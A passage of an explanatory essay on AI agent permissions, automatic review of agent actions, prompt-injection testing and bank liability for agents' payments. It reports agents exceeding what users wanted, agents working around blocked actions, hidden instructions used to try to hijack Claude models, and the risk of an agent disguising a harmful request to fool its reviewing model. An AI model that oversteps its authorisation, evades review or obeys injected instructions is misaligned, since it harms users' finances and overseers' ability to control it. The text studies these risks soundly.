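These results are less impressive than they look. People had allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so a system that approved everything would have been right 69% of the time. Wu and colleagues' system was right only 66.9% of the time when it had no record of a person's earlier choices. The test also left out requests where people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which were probably harder to predict.

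A system that perfectly predicts a user's choice can still make a bad decision. When participants wrongly believed that a task required some piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A system that learns from their choices will also overshare.

AI companies have mostly taken a different approach, in which a separate AI model judges whether each action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company:

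| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the isolated workspace | 9,280 |
| Left it with the reviewing model's approval | 713 |
| Blocked, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Blocked, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Without the reviewing model, the user would have received 720 prompts instead of three. With it, at 50 actions a day, the driver would see about one prompt every two months. A prompt that rare is more likely to get his attention.

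A similar system, auto mode, became the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the system with human reviewers. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

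The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is much more direct evidence that people become less careful with agents' approval prompts than the high approval rates among ordinary users. The tester and auto mode both let the command through in 110 cases. Adding human review to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

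The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so people might be more careful at home. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should have made them relatively easy for software to recognise. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An outside test of an early version used deliberately ambiguous cases, and auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

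### Trusting the software that checks

With automatic review, the user has to trust the reviewing model as well as the agent, and could use such a system for years without learning how often it makes mistakes. If the reviewing model wrongly approves an action, the user sees no prompt. If it correctly blocks one, the agent often finds another way, and the user may not notice that either.

The company can learn much faster than a user can, because it sees reviews from all its users and can stage attacks. Apollo Research tested auto mode with simulated attacks, and the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a separate test, Trajectory Labs used hidden instructions to try to hijack three Claude models, 720 times each, and never succeeded. By the rule of three, the success rate for each model could still be as high as one in 240. That limit is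 uncertain, because the test used only 72 different scenarios, each run ten times, and real attackers can change their methods.

Users have to rely on the company to report such results fully, although it has a commercial interest in making its agent look safe. An update could change the agent and the reviewing model at the same time. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could mislead their system, and that an agent hiding its intentions might make a harmful request look harmless. Automatic review makes harm less likely, but it doesn't cap the loss if it misses a harmful request, so it works best alongside isolation and spending limits.

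### Who pays for an agent's mistake

In October 2026, Bank of America emailed customers asking them not to give their usernames and passwords to AI agents. It warned those who did that "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). The warning does not override federal protection against unauthorised electronic transfers. Morgan Stanley has reportedly begun blocking agents it has not approved, and JPMorganChase and Citi are restricting agents' access.

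It is hard to decide whether a transfer made by an agent is unauthorised. Regulation E, the American rule on electronic transfers, limits what customers lose if a thief uses their account. But if a customer gives someone a card or login, the rule generally treats that person's transfers as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under credit card law, whether a purchase is unauthorised also depends on whether the buyer had the cardholder's authority. A customer whose agent buys the wrong flight will struggle to argue that they never authorised it to buy one.

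It is less clear who should pay if an agent goes far beyond its instructions or obeys a stranger's email. The customer, the agent's maker and the bank could each blame the others, and Keverenge reports that the financial industry has not settled the question. Shared passwords make such disputes harder to resolve, because the bank may not be able to tell whether the customer or the agent made a payment. If the agent had its own token, the bank could see which payments it made and what the customer had allowed.

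Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and the recipient's firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse claims from people who were grossly negligent, unless those people were vulnerable. In the first three months, victims got back 86% of the money they lost in scams the rules covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. The rules cover only deception, so they would not help someone whose agent sent money to the wrong account by mistake.

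Firms that must pay for losses have a reason to prevent them, and they are better placed to do so than any one customer because they see failures across all their customers' accounts.

### Whether protection makes people careless

The opposing argument is that people who know someone else will cover a loss have less reason to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard. A customer who expects a refund might let an agent make transfers without checking them. The £100 deduction and the exception for gross negligence are meant to keep people careful.

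Some evidence from outside banking supports the worry. In the 15-month phishing trial by Lain and colleagues, training may have made employees feel safe and click more. Drivers also paid less attention as they got used to partial automation. But nobody promised to pay for losses in either case, so these results show at most that people may relax when they feel protected.

Moral hazard also requires people to know they are taking a risk. Most of the cryptocurrency fraud victims the FBI contacted in 2025 did not know they were being scammed, so the prospect of a refund can hardly have made them careless. That prospect may have more effect on people deciding whether to connect a bank account to an agent, because they know they are making a choice.

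Reimbursement can reduce losses even if it makes people less careful. If it made customers 20% more likely to authorise a bad transfer, but banks responded by blocking 30% of bad transfers, total losses would still fall by 16%. To measure both effects, a bank could randomly vary the deduction and compare how often customers report losses, although customers with a larger deduction might also report fewer of their small losses.

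Anthropic's usage data do not show that automatic review led to more harm. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and looking only at flagged sessions could distort the comparison.

### What the limits cost

The safest connection to a bank account is often the least useful. Some banks offer read-only connections, which let an agent analyse someone's spending but not move money. The driver's agent could tell him whether he can afford a flight, but he would have to pay for it himself. Isolation also has practical drawbacks. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Companies also complained that their security software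 couldn't monitor what the agent was doing inside the virtual machine.

Some protections tie people to one provider. Consumers mostly choose synced passkeys, according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication*. Synced passkeys are copied between a person's devices, usually through an account with a company such as Apple or Google. Someone who loses access to that account could lose many logins at once, and someone who switches to another company may have to set up their passkeys again. Banks that decide which AI agents can connect could likewise favour large partners or their own products. When Bank of America warned about outside agents, it also promoted its own investments in AI.

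Users can also undo a protection that gets in their way. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustration with permission prompts led people to give Codex full access, or to approve whole categories of commands in advance. 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

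People have less reason to switch off limits that rarely interrupt them. Companies could also make some limits impossible to switch off, but then users couldn't make an exception even when they had a good reason. A fixed $500 monthly cap would protect a user from most of the harm a bad payment could do, but it would also stop his agent from booking an $800 flight to Lisbon when his daughter was ill.
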